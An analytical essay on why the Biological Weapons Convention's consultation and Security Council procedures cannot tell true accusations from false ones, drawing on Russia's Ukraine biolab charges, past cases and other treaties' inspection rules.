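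During the conference Russia also left the Eastern European Group, one of the regional groups that nominate presidents for BWC meetings, and formed a new group with itself as the only member. Under the final document, this group will work on the same basis as the others, including those with dozens of members.

Delegations did agree to set up a working group on strengthening the BWC, open to all states parties. It would meet for 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026, cover seven topics, including compliance and verification, and consider "possible legally-binding measures". Delegations also gave the treaty's secretariat a fourth full-time post. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, said this was "as far as we could go". The agreement was still a real step forward, because the treaty's last negotiations on inspections had collapsed in 2001.

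### The same charges in four forums

Russia brought its accusation to the new working group in August 2023, in a paper with questions about American and Ukrainian compliance. It repeated the charges in October at the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and in December it submitted further papers to the working group and the yearly meeting of states parties. One of these papers contained a 64-page report by a Russian parliamentary commission. In *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* (2024), Lentzos describes how the United States and Ukraine rejected the charges each time. The United States added that it would not discuss the matter further with Russia.

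The refusal is understandable after the week in Geneva, but it made it easier for Russia to claim that nobody would answer its questions.

Other governments protected the treaty's routine business by describing the dispute without judging it. In 2022 the UN General Assembly's First Committee added a paragraph on the consultative meeting to its yearly resolution on the BWC. The paragraph noted that Russia had asked questions, that the United States and Ukraine had responded, and that there was no consensus. In 2023 the committee added a paragraph on Russia's Article VI complaint, which recorded that the Security Council had not adopted Russia's draft resolution but did not give the vote count. The committee adopted both yearly resolutions without a vote, which kept Russia and its critics behind a common text.

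### What the American intelligence chief released

On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing United States Director of National Intelligence, announced that she had found evidence of American funding for more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. Her office, ODNI, coordinates the American intelligence agencies. In its press release, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), she accused "powerful people" of covering up the laboratories and calling anyone who mentioned them a traitor. She also raised concerns about "gain-of-function" research, experiments that give a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily.

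The announcement came with four slides, which ODNI (2026) had declassified on 23 April. The release and the slides contain several claims, only some of which concern the BWC.

| Subject | What ODNI claimed | Would it breach the BWC? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding | The United States supported more than 120 laboratories, over 40 of them in Ukraine | No, if the work was peaceful |
| Pathogens | Many laboratories worked with dangerous germs, and some in Ukraine stored germs from the Soviet weapons era | Only without a peaceful purpose |
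| Gain-of-function research | It took place "in some cases" | Only without a peaceful purpose |
| Oversight | There was "very little visibility or oversight" | Not in itself |
| Secrecy | Officials hid the laboratories from the American public | No |
| Weapons work | No claim that the United States or Ukraine did any | Yes |

The slides do mention biological weapons (BW). One describes the Ukrainian laboratories as a "repository of BW and disease causing pathogens" and lists anthrax, plague, Ebola and other agents, but gives no laboratory or quantity for any of them. Another is titled "Web of Connections to U.S. BW Defense Industry", but defence against biological weapons is lawful. The only evidence visible on that slide is that the United States paid for a study of the genomes of bird flu and other viruses, and for the laboratories where it took place.

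The slide on intelligence analysis deals with a specific site, a veterinary institute in Kharkiv. According to EurAsian Times' *Tulsi Gabbard Blows Lid Off U.S. Biolabs Network*, analysts thought the institute "probably houses at least some dangerous pathogens". They were worried about safety failings in areas where staff handled *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people. They also noted that Russia had accused the United States of weapons work in a basement there, and that the virology building did have a basement. The existence of a basement does not confirm that weapons work took place in it. The analysts judged that the institute "almost certainly" remained vulnerable to Russian information operations, as well as to seizure or damage.

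### Was any of it new?

Gabbard's charge of a cover-up is the easiest to check, and it is wrong about Ukraine. Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's Not-So-Shocking Revelation of U.S.-Funded Veterinary Biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) quotes a Pentagon fact sheet from 11 March 2022, which put American spending there at about $200 million since 2005 and the number of laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites at 46. One of ODNI's own slides lists building costs for four laboratories, totalling about $9.3 million, and cites a public source, the "Ukraine Embassy website", on whether two of them had permits to handle dangerous pathogens. The most expensive laboratory, at about $3.5 million, was at the Odessa anti-plague institute, whose collection Russia had questioned in Geneva.

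The claim about gain-of-function research is harder to judge. DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the programme, stated in its *Ukraine Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* that it sponsored no such research. Gabbard did not say which laboratories had done it. Both statements could be true, because her claim covered work funded by any part of the American government in more than 30 countries. But her release gives no reason to think the research took place in Ukraine.

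Independent reviewers found no evidence of weapons work. The Belarusian Investigative Center's *Swine fever, not bioweapons* (2026) examined the documents after a presenter on the Belarusian television channel ONT claimed they had proved his channel right. The documents list projects including a quick test for avian influenza and a study of swine fever in wild boar, which appears to be the study Russia complained about in 2022. They also suggest that the Kharkiv institute may have taken part in Soviet weapons programmes. Gabbard wrote in March 2022 that she was "not convinced" there were biological weapons or weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and that her concern was about laboratories in a war zone.

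Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from an American graduate programme in biodefence, gave the harshest review. It reported that none of the four slides came from a finished intelligence product, that one was a draft memo with unresolved comments in the margins, and that another contained a grossly inaccurate map. The newsletter is not neutral, since the programme's director had already defended Ukraine's record and strongly criticised Gabbard's time in office. But ODNI published the slides, so readers can check most of these points.

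Pandora Report also endorsed a claim by Laura Loomer, an American political activist, that the last two slides came directly from a Russian briefing. If so, American budget data and a contractor's documents had passed into Russian propaganda and then into an American intelligence release, which Russia could present as independent confirmation.

Ukraine's foreign ministry replied on 13 June, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. It said that Ukraine had never developed, produced or stockpiled biological weapons, and that the laboratories were ordinary diagnostic, research and reference centres for human and animal health. It added that the 2022 consultations had confirmed no accusation and had closed the matter. The ministry is correct that no accusation was confirmed. Its claim that the matter was closed is Ukraine's own view, because the states parties recorded only that they had reached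 no consensus.

### How Russia used the release

The release helped Russia mainly by blurring the difference between an American-funded laboratory and an American weapons laboratory. DisinfoWatch's *Tulsi Gabbard Biolab Report Feeds Russian State Anti-Ukraine Media Narratives* warned that accurate details could be arranged to support a false conclusion, with real laboratories presented as "U.S. biolabs".

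In September the Russian newspaper Kommersant did almost exactly this. Its article *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* described Gabbard's material as showing that about 40 "biolaboratories of the USA" were in Ukraine. The article was about a complaint by Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, that neither the United States nor Ukraine had answered Russia's questions. He took their silence as proof that they could not dispute Russia's facts.

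Ryabkov told a BWC seminar in Moscow on 24 September that Russia had put dozens of questions and received no official answer or comment on the substance, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (*МИД сообщил об итогах проведения семинара КБТО в Москве*, 2026). His ministry had organised the two-day seminar for delegations from former Soviet states and international organisations. The working papers from 2022 show that his claim is untrue, although some of the answers in them were incomplete.

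Konstantin Vorontsov, who had led the Russian delegation in Geneva, took the accusation to the First Committee in October. The Venezuelan newspaper Últimas Noticias reported his speech sympathetically and cited Gabbard's release in support of it. According to the newspaper, Russia claimed that military biological work was still going on in Ukrainian laboratories and that American staff had hurriedly removed materials and strains in 2022 to continue the work elsewhere. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, but the second makes the first harder to believe. If the Americans moved the programme out, Russia needs separate evidence that it also continued in Ukraine.

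None of these reports mentions a new request for a consultative meeting or a new complaint to the Security Council. Kommersant noted that the dispute alone would not lead to an investigation, which would require a separate procedural decision. Russia's restraint is a little surprising, because several Council members had asked for better evidence in 2022 and Russia now had a document from the accused government's own intelligence office. Russia may have kept to press statements and speeches because it recognised that the slides would not stand up to close questioning, or because it saw little point in another vote it was likely to lose.

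### Pressure on the Secretary-General's Mechanism

Russia has also tried to change the rules of the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which Lentzos calls the only independent international instrument for investigating the alleged use of biological weapons. In 2022 the First Committee rejected a Russian resolution on the mechanism for the third time, with 30 votes in favour, 65 against and 77 abstentions. Russia said it only wanted to let willing governments say whether the rules needed updating. The United States, the European Union and New Zealand opposed the resolution. They argued, among other things, that the rules had been reviewed in 2007 and already allowed for updates, and that the resolution would undermine the mechanism's independence.

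Russia then sought a review of the mechanism without a vote, asking the Secretary-General directly in June 2023 and again in October 2026, in a joint statement with 17 other countries. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from Russian state media, lists them as Algeria, Belarus, Bolivia, Burkina Faso, Burundi, the Central African Republic, China, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Mali, Nicaragua, Niger, Tajikistan and Venezuela. The countries pointed out that the mechanism's basic principles date from 1989 and that the General Assembly approved them in 1990.

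Rules from 1990 may well need revision, and signing the statement did not commit anyone to the charges about Ukraine. But Russia's other positions give grounds for suspicion, because it was asking for an investigation of its charges while resisting investigators it could not block. In December 2023 it submitted a paper on behalf of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance it leads. The members opposed new international mechanisms that would "bypass the UN Security Council", where Russia has a veto. They also opposed a proposal for a unit in the UN Secretariat to investigate alleged attacks, and objected to voluntary laboratory visits as an alternative to verification.

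### Few new accusers

Russia has persuaded few governments to go further than they did in 2022. At the First Committee in 2023, China called for a continued review of American compliance and complained that the United States had given no meaningful clarifications. Iran accused the United States of developing biological weapons, a stronger charge than any it had made in Geneva. Eight governments and the European Union challenged Russia at the same session. Cuba, Syria and Zimbabwe, three of the eight sponsors of Russia's 2022 statement on Ukraine, are missing from the 2026 statement on the mechanism, although the later statement was about a different subject.

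The BWC has also continued to grow. It had 185 states parties at the end of 2022, after Namibia joined, 186 a year later, after South Sudan joined, and 189 by May 2025. The new members suggest that the dispute has not deterred countries from joining, but joining demands little of a country with no weapons programme, because the convention has no inspectors. The 2022 total of yearly reports cannot show how the dispute affected participation, because the reports were due months before the Geneva meeting.

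More encouragingly, the quarrel has made some governments more interested in verification. China told the working group in 2023 that recent disputes over compliance had shown the "necessity and urgency" of a verification mechanism. Russia submitted its own ideas for one, and Iran wanted a legally binding agreement. One independent observer thought the United States had softened its long opposition to legally binding measures. But the United States still argued that periodic inspections of biological facilities would not provide the information needed to verify compliance.

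### The working group's last planned session

By August 2025 the outline of a compromise was visible. CBW Events (2025), which publishes the analyst Richard Guthrie's daily reports on BWC meetings, described a first phase that the tenth review conference could approve in 2027. It would include another open-ended working group, this time on compliance and verification, and two new mechanisms, one of them to review developments in science and technology.

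Turning the outline into an agreed text has been slow. The group's report needs consensus (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025), so any one government can block it. The December 2025 session closed without a final report, and the chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, scheduled another session for February (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). That session brought "modest progress" and a new draft from the chairman, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

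CBW Events (2026) recorded that in August 2026 delegations settled more of the text on science and technology, including how to replace members of a proposed reporting committee. They remained far apart on transfer controls, the rules that let states restrict exports of biological materials and equipment. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, singles out this issue as deeply contested. Transfer controls had divided negotiators long before Russia made its charges about Ukraine. The accusations have made consensus harder to reach, but the group would have struggled to reach it anyway.

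President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the BWC. He did not explain what data the system would use or who would run it. Software could compare yearly reports with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images faster than a secretariat of four people can. But the dispute over Odessa was about why an institute had kept particular tubes, and the reason was not in its records. To settle such a dispute, an AI system would need better records or someone on site to obtain them.

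The working group has five negotiating days left, at its tenth session from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. If delegations fail to agree on a report, the 2027 review conference will open without joint recommendations. If they agree on one that follows the 2025 outline, the new group on compliance and verification would report to the eleventh review conference, around 2032, and Guthrie hoped that substantive negotiations would follow.

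## Why could neither procedure tell a true accusation from a false one?

Jozef Goldblat predicted this problem in 1972, the year the BWC opened for signature, in a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. He wrote that friendly governments do not need a clause telling them to consult, and he called such a clause "inoperative" between countries that are at war or refuse to cooperate for other reasons. He also expected even a minor charge to become a political controversy at once, because the treaty provided no technical stage before the charge went to the Security Council.

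Both disputes fit his warning. Cuba and the United States had not had full diplomatic relations since 1961, and Russia was at war with Ukraine. But hostility can't be the whole explanation, because courts settle cases between people who hate each other. The BWC's procedures also lack several things that a court has.

### The parties to the dispute share in the decision

A consultative meeting decides by consensus, and both the accuser and the accused take part, so either can block a finding it dislikes. The meeting therefore ends without agreement, whether or not the charge is true.

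States parties could in theory vote. According to The Trench, rule 28 allows a decision by special majority if delegations still disagree 48 hours after someone requests a vote. Russia would probably have lost such a vote in September 2022, since 42 governments rejected its charges and only nine, including Russia, made them or thought questions remained. But most of the 42 were helping Ukraine in the war. A vote would have ended the deadlock, but the result would have partly reflected alliances, and an honest accuser with few allies could lose in the same way.

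A permanent member of the Security Council can veto even a technical inquiry into itself or an ally, which Goldblat called "a manifest inequality of obligations". He did not expect the great powers to give up their veto over the verdict, but he hoped they would at least promise, formally or informally, not to veto the start of an investigation. In his 1997 overview for the ICRC, he recalled that the BWC's negotiators had considered such a waiver but not accepted it.

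### Nobody collects evidence independently

Under Article VI, an accuser should provide "all possible evidence", but states do not have to report even the biological agents they lawfully produce. Goldblat could not see how a government would obtain proof of a secret programme by legal means. The alternative is spying, and a few states are much better at it than others. He added in 1997 that a government with good intelligence may keep quiet to protect its source, or for political reasons. Which breaches come to light therefore depends partly on which states have good intelligence and whether they want to make an accusation.

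In both disputes the two sides supplied nearly all the evidence. Other governments could check it for consistency, but a careful liar can produce consistent documents, and an honest official can produce inconsistent ones by mistake.

A visit can reveal more. The Trench mentions Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who defected in 1992. After visiting American installations, he realised that his government's story about a secret American weapons programme was untrue. His change of mind does not amount to a finding, and hosts can choose what visitors see, but he knew from his own work what a weapons programme looked like.

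Goldblat wanted to separate fact-finding from political judgement. A standing body of recognised experts would travel quickly at any party's request, work to agreed criteria and report its findings. The Security Council would then decide how to respond. He conceded that a guilty state would probably keep the experts out, but he thought the body's existence would deter some cheating. An innocent state could also invite the experts in to clear its name. Without such a body, he wrote in 1997, governments can make ill-considered allegations "with impunity".

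### No agreed standard of proof

States parties never specified what kind of proof an accuser must bring, as Zanders points out. They also never decided which side has to prove its case. In 1997 Cuba thought the United States should explain the mist from its aircraft, while the United States thought Cuba should show that the mist contained insects.

A government that puts the burden of proof on the accuser will reject a weak case, while one that expects the accused to remove every doubt will call the same case unresolved. In the Cuban case, eight governments saw no link between the flight and the infestation, while China and Vietnam found it impossible to decide. The two groups may have disagreed about the standard of proof more than about the facts. The elected members of the Security Council also differed over the standard in 2022, when they asked for anything from "credible evidence" to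 "probable cause".

Under an agreed standard, governments would have had to say which part of an accusation lacked support, and the accuser would have known what to look for, although the standard would not have produced any new facts.

### Lawful and unlawful work look alike

This difficulty matters much more for the Ukrainian case than for the Cuban one. Cuba had to prove that a deliberate release of crop pests had happened, since nobody could have defended such a release as peaceful. Russia had to prove the purpose of work that everyone agreed was taking place.

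Goldblat pointed out in 1972 that states had no agreed criteria for how much of an agent a medical or defensive programme may hold, and no one to judge whether the amount was justified. At some stages, preparing a defence against biological weapons can look exactly like preparing an attack. He suggested that governments make their defensive work less suspicious by sharing information about it, agreeing on standard protective equipment and ending the secrecy around biological research.

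In 1997 Goldblat added that inspectors cannot keep accounts of biological material as they can in some other fields of arms control. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and look for a shortfall, but that method fails for microbes because a large stock can be grown from a single tube. He concluded that "hostile intentions, like any other intentions, cannot be verified".

Investigators often infer intentions from physical evidence. A factory that fills bombs or a test range for sprays would be hard to explain as public health work. UN inspectors uncovered an extensive biological weapons programme in Iraq in the 1990s. Early research may remain ambiguous even under close inspection, but inspectors with enough access can settle many other cases.

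### Changing the charge costs nothing

Cuba made one charge, about one flight and one insect species, and kept to it, so the other states parties could concentrate on whether the flight and the insect were connected. Russia made a much wider range of charges and kept adding new ones.

The BWC's rules do nothing to discourage repeated accusations. An accuser does not have to list its charges in advance, withdraw the ones that fail or wait before it tries again. Zanders reports that in August 2023 Russia told BWC members that a state may start Article V proceedings as often as it likes, and that Russia might resume the consultation if it obtained fresh evidence. Russia was right that the rules set no limit. A strict limit would have a drawback, though, because an honest accuser may need a second attempt when new evidence appears.

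The Cuban case suggests that shifting charges make a dispute worse but do not cause the basic failure. Cuba's charge was narrow and stable, but the meeting still could not decide whether it was true. Nobody had collected evidence independently, and the parties took part in the decision.

### What is a "no consensus" worth?

A simple calculation shows how much these weaknesses matter. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Cuba, Russia or any other country.

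Suppose that out of 100 accusations, 20 are true and 80 are false. An outsider who knows only this should give each accusation a 20% chance of being true. Suppose also that a consultative meeting ends in "no consensus" 90% of the time, whether or not the accusation is true. Now suppose that an inspectorate investigates the same 100 accusations instead, and that it detects 70% of real breaches and wrongly reports a breach in 5% of innocent states.

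| Outcome | True charges (of 20) | False charges (of 80) | Chance that a charge with this outcome is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting reaches no consensus | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Inspectors report a breach | 14 | 4 | about 78% |
| Inspectors report no breach | 6 | 76 | about 7% |

Each outcome multiplies the odds that the charge is true by a ratio, which is the probability of that outcome if the charge is true divided by its probability if the charge is false. The starting odds here are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An adverse report multiplies them by 0.70/0.05, or 14, which raises them to 3.5 to 1. A clean report multiplies them by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. The ratio for "no consensus" is 1, so that outcome leaves the odds unchanged, and so would more meetings of the same kind.

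The inspectorate in the example misses six of the 20 real breaches, so a clean report does not prove innocence. It also accuses four innocent states, which would need some way to appeal.

Real inspectors might do much worse. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001, arguing that the traditional approach, which had worked well for many other weapons, was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). If he was right and inspectors caught only 20% of real breaches, a clean report would lower the chance of a breach from 20% to about 17%, too little to justify an inspection. An adverse report would raise it to 50%.

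The risk of a false finding also grows when an accuser keeps changing the charge. If inspectors have a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach on each charge, an innocent state that faces ten charges has about a 40% chance of at least one false finding, assuming the errors are independent. The accuser could then quote the adverse report and ignore those that cleared its rival.

### Sverdlovsk, a true accusation that failed

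If this diagnosis is right, true accusations should fail as easily as false ones. The best-known accusation against the Soviet Union was true, and it failed. In March 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme. It suspected that anthrax spores had escaped from a Soviet biological facility in Sverdlovsk and caused an outbreak there in April and May 1979. The Soviet Union confirmed the outbreak but blamed it on contaminated meat sold in violation of veterinary rules.

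According to the National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, the Soviet news agency TASS replied on 24 March 1980 with an article entitled "A Germ of Lying", which called the accusation part of a plan to spur the arms race.

The Soviet denial was indignant but also plausible, because anthrax was already present in the region's soil. Officials said that cattle had caught the disease from contaminated bone meal and that people had then eaten meat from illegal private sales. The Los Angeles Times (1992) described this account as having had "the ring of truth". In May 1980 Soviet specialists published the account in a medical journal and reported anthrax bacteria in meat from two households with human cases.

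The United States tried to settle the matter privately. *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance*, a memo from October 1986, mentions numerous formal American diplomatic approaches, which the Soviet Union had rebuffed until shortly before then. Émigrés reported an accident at a military site. The American government stood by its accusation, but outsiders had to choose between the émigrés' reports and a detailed medical explanation.

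In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian authorities admitted a breach of the BWC. President Boris Yeltsin said he had gone to Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, about the Sverdlovsk facilities, and that Andropov had ordered the defence minister to close them. Yeltsin later learned that the military had moved the laboratories to another region and continued the work. The Soviet programme had employed up to 65,000 people while the Soviet Union was a depositary of the treaty and assured other states that it had no biological weapons.

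Yeltsin also let in foreign investigators, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. His team worked out where the victims had been when the spores escaped and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. This was strong evidence for a leak, and the team needed access to the city and the victims' families to get it. Some Russian officials have still kept to the meat story, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

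The United States never took the charge to a consultative meeting, an option states parties had only just created in 1980. A meeting would have done little to help, because the Soviet Union could have blocked any finding. Inspectors might not have helped much either, as long as the Soviet Union could refuse to admit them.

In September 1981, eighteen months after its first charge, the United States accused the Soviet Union of involvement in producing and using fungal poisons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The case became known as "Yellow Rain" because witnesses had described enemy aircraft spraying a yellow material. Moscow again denied everything, but this time several laboratories failed to confirm the initial positive tests, and some leading scientists found that the yellow material consisted largely of the droppings of wild honeybees. A team of UN experts could not determine whether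 the accusation was true.

One government had accused the same rival twice, probably once rightly and once wrongly, and the rival had denied both accusations in much the same way. An outsider who knew only the accusations and the denials could not have told which accusation was true.

### Korea, where the accuser's ally refused an inquiry

A United Nations (2004) background paper mentions a case from long before the BWC. In 1952 North Korea and China accused UN forces of using biological weapons in the Korean War. The United States, which led those forces, denied the charge and proposed that the International Committee of the Red Cross investigate. In July the Soviet Union, which supported the charge, vetoed the proposal in the Security Council.

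North Korea and China instead received a commission sponsored by the World Peace Council, a pro-Soviet organisation. The British biochemist Joseph Needham was its best-known member. The commission relied heavily on specimens and witnesses that its hosts provided, and it endorsed the charge.

Evidence of fabrication appeared decades later. In 1998 the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported on Soviet documents from 1952 and 1953, and the researchers Kathryn Weathersby and Milton Leitenberg published translations and an analysis. In the documents, Soviet officials describe helping to create false evidence of infected areas, and after Stalin's death the Soviet leadership tells Mao Zedong that the accusations were fictitious. Wu Zhili, who had run the Chinese army's medical service in Korea, also called the affair a false alarm in a 2013 memoir.

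The historians Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman, who had argued that the American attacks were real, objected that the documents were handwritten copies, with no published originals or photographs to check them against. This is a serious weakness. Wu's memoir, which comes from the Chinese side, supports the documents' account, so it is more likely that the accusation was fabricated, but historians cannot settle the question without the originals.

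The Soviet veto alone did not prove the charge false. North Korea and China had some reason to distrust an inquiry requested by the UN Security Council, because UN forces were fighting them in Korea. But they accepted a commission arranged by their own allies, which suggests they objected to losing control of the result.

### Is it worse to refuse an inquiry or to rig one?

In 2022 China told the Security Council not to block Russia's request for an investigation, and Russia has since treated supposedly unanswered questions as proof that it was right. Both positions rest on the common-sense idea that an innocent state has little to fear from an inquiry, so a refusal looks like concealment. Goldblat would have agreed in part, since he wrote in 1972 that military secrecy could never justify keeping inspectors out of biological laboratories.

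A refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose again that 20 of 100 accusations are true, and that guilty states refuse an inquiry 80% of the time. If the investigators are independent, perhaps only 20% of innocent states refuse. Then 16 guilty and 16 innocent states refuse, so a refusal raises the chance of guilt from 20% to 50%. If the accuser has designed the inquiry and sits on it, perhaps 75% of innocent states refuse. Then 16 guilty and 60 innocent states refuse, so a refusal raises the chance of guilt only to about 21%.

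Russia had drafted the mandate for the inquiry that the United States faced in November 2022, set its deadline and given itself a seat. An innocent state would also have had reason to refuse, so the American refusal was weak evidence of guilt. Britain, France and the United States also had good reason to think that such an inquiry would reward Russia for making the accusation. If the chance of guilt were 20% beforehand, a guilty verdict from a biased commission that condemned 90% of guilty states and 80% of innocent ones would raise it only to about 22%, yet Russia could have presented the commission's report as a finding of the Security Council.

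A rigged inquiry is worse than a refusal to hold one, because it can persuade people of something false, while a refusal leaves their beliefs roughly unchanged. But besides refusing, the Western governments could have proposed a commission of neutral scientists with a realistic deadline. Russia's response would have given other governments some evidence about its motives.

Russia's record on inquiries is inconsistent. When Georgia opened the Lugar laboratory to foreign experts in 2018, Russia dismissed the invitation because such visits have no formal status under the BWC, according to The Trench. Lentzos and Littlewood recall that in the 1990s negotiations Russia and China insisted that consultation procedures stay voluntary and that the rules prevent "frivolous requests" for investigations. Russia's 2022 complaint illustrates why that concern was reasonable.

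### Is it enough to isolate the accuser?

Perhaps the procedures need not establish the truth, as long as they show an accuser that few governments believe the accusation. In *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, Zanders called the 2022 consultation inconclusive but noted that a large majority of the participating states had rejected the charges. This result was useful because Russia could no longer claim wide support, and governments deciding whether to accept American help with their own laboratories could see that most participants considered such work lawful.

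The statements also contained information that the formal outcome, "no consensus", did not. They showed that Russia's friends were reluctant to endorse its charges, which should make an outsider think the charges were less likely to be true.

But governments can isolate an honest accuser too. If states parties had voted on Sverdlovsk in 1980, many would probably have followed their alliances, and some neutral ones might have believed the Soviet claim that contaminated meat caused the outbreak. Isolation also depends on governments speaking up. Lentzos and Littlewood warned before the 2022 meeting that the greater danger came from countries that found the evidence unconvincing but stayed silent. In the end, 25 of the participating states published no view.

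Isolating the accuser also does not clear the accused. Ukraine left Geneva with many sympathetic statements but no finding it could show to anyone who still had doubts. Zanders warns that half-remembered stories can revive suspicion years after they were refuted.

Even an independent finding might not have changed Russia's position. The Trench points out that Russia rejected every finding about Syria's use of chemical weapons from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has its own inspectors and certified laboratories. But an inspectors' report might still have helped the 37 governments in Geneva that either declined to take a side or published no view.

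## How do other procedures test accusations and discourage bad faith?

Two later treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, contain much of what the BWC lacks. Both let a state request an inspection on a rival's territory at short notice, and both have rules against abusing that right. The Secretary-General's Mechanism is looser, but it is the only one of the three that covers biological weapons.

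| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | Secretary-General's Mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may ask | Any state party | Any state party | Any UN member |
| Evidence needed | "All appropriate information" behind the concern | Data from the treaty's sensors or a state's own technical monitoring | A report of possible use |
| Who can stop the inquiry | Three quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | The Executive Council, unless 30 of its 51 members vote in favour | The Secretary-General, or the state that controls the site |
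| When inspectors arrive | As little as 12 hours after the accused state learns of the request | Within six days of the request | When a team is ready and the host admits it |
| What an abusive accuser risks | Paying some of the cost | Paying for preparations; losing the right to request inspections or sit on the Council for a time | No set penalty |

### Challenge inspections under the chemical treaty

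Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any state party may request a challenge inspection of any place on another's territory, but it must explain what caused its concern. The state sends the request to the Executive Council of 41 governments and to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to land.

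The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of all its members, or 31, vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. No state has a veto, and the inspection goes ahead if 11 members decline to vote against it.

The accused state must let the inspectors in, but the rules on managed access let it protect secrets unrelated to the convention. If it wants to keep part of a site closed, it must make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way to show compliance. The inspectors must report how much access and cooperation they received. A guilty state still has some time to clean up, because the convention's Verification Annex allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site.

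The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a milder procedure, in which a state that receives a request for clarification must answer within ten days and explain how its answer resolves the doubt. If the Council is involved, it may respond to an inadequate first answer by asking the Director-General to have experts examine the data and write a factual report. Russia gave the United States the same ten days to answer its paper in June 2022, but the BWC did not make that deadline binding.

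No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. A government that suspects a rival may hold back because it might have to reveal intelligence, a clean report would embarrass it, or the rival could request an inspection in return. The procedure may still deter cheating, since a cheat cannot rule out an inspection, but this effect is hard to measure.

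### Thirty votes for a test-ban inspection

The test-ban treaty has the opposite default, in that an on-site inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members of the Executive Council vote for it (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and the accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself once the Director-General asks. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion but not vote. After 25 days the inspectors send the Council a progress report, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members vote to end it.

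The rule on evidence is also stricter. A request must rest on data from the treaty's worldwide sensor network, on technical information a state has lawfully gathered by its own means, such as satellites, or on both. A defector's story alone would apparently not be enough. According to the American analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, some governments wanted to exclude national monitoring because states with better equipment could use it selectively. The United States insisted on keeping it.

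This rule works because an independent network exists. According to the Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024), the network can reliably detect all but the smallest weapon tests, so an accuser would find it hard to invent a large explosion. No such network can detect germs in a freezer. If the BWC accepted only technical data of this kind, it would shut out most true accusations along with the false ones.

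Russia's 2022 accusation would probably have led to an inspection under the chemical treaty's voting rule but not under the test-ban treaty's. In Lentzos's count of 88 governments in Geneva, 42 rejected the charges and nine either made them or thought questions remained. If each treaty's council had the same mix of views and its members voted accordingly, about 20 of the 41 members of the chemical treaty's council would have opposed an inspection, well short of the 31 needed to stop one. About five of the 51 members of the test-ban treaty's council would have supported an inspection, which requires 30 votes.

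Russia would therefore have got an inspection under the chemical rule but not under the test-ban rule. The same would be true of an honest accuser with few allies. The test-ban rule spares innocent states some unnecessary inspections, but it could block an inquiry into a real breach. The chemical rule seems better for a treaty on biological weapons, because accusers will seldom have evidence strong enough to persuade 30 governments in four days.

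The test-ban treaty is not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The sensors already operate and inspectors have practised in exercises, but Open Nuclear Network notes that the procedure for consultation and clarification has received far less attention.

### Would the penalties deter a dishonest accuser?

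The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties both require states to refrain from unfounded inspection requests, but the penalties are modest. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the Council must consider whether a state that abuses the process should bear any of the cost. The test-ban treaty, in the Centre for International Law's text, allows its Council to charge the accuser for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or suspend its right to serve on the Council.

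The test-ban penalties apply when the Council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason. An accuser isn't penalized simply because inspectors find nothing, though the Council must still consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. This is sensible, because an accuser can be wrong without being dishonest. If every mistaken request led to a penalty, governments would report only the breaches they were almost sure of.

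Having to pay for inspectors' travel would hardly deter a government that wants publicity. Suspending the right to make requests would be more useful against an accuser that keeps adding accusations, as Russia did in 2022. But these penalties are untested, and neither treaty penalises a government that makes its accusation only at press conferences. Heavy penalties might also encourage governments to avoid the formal procedure altogether.

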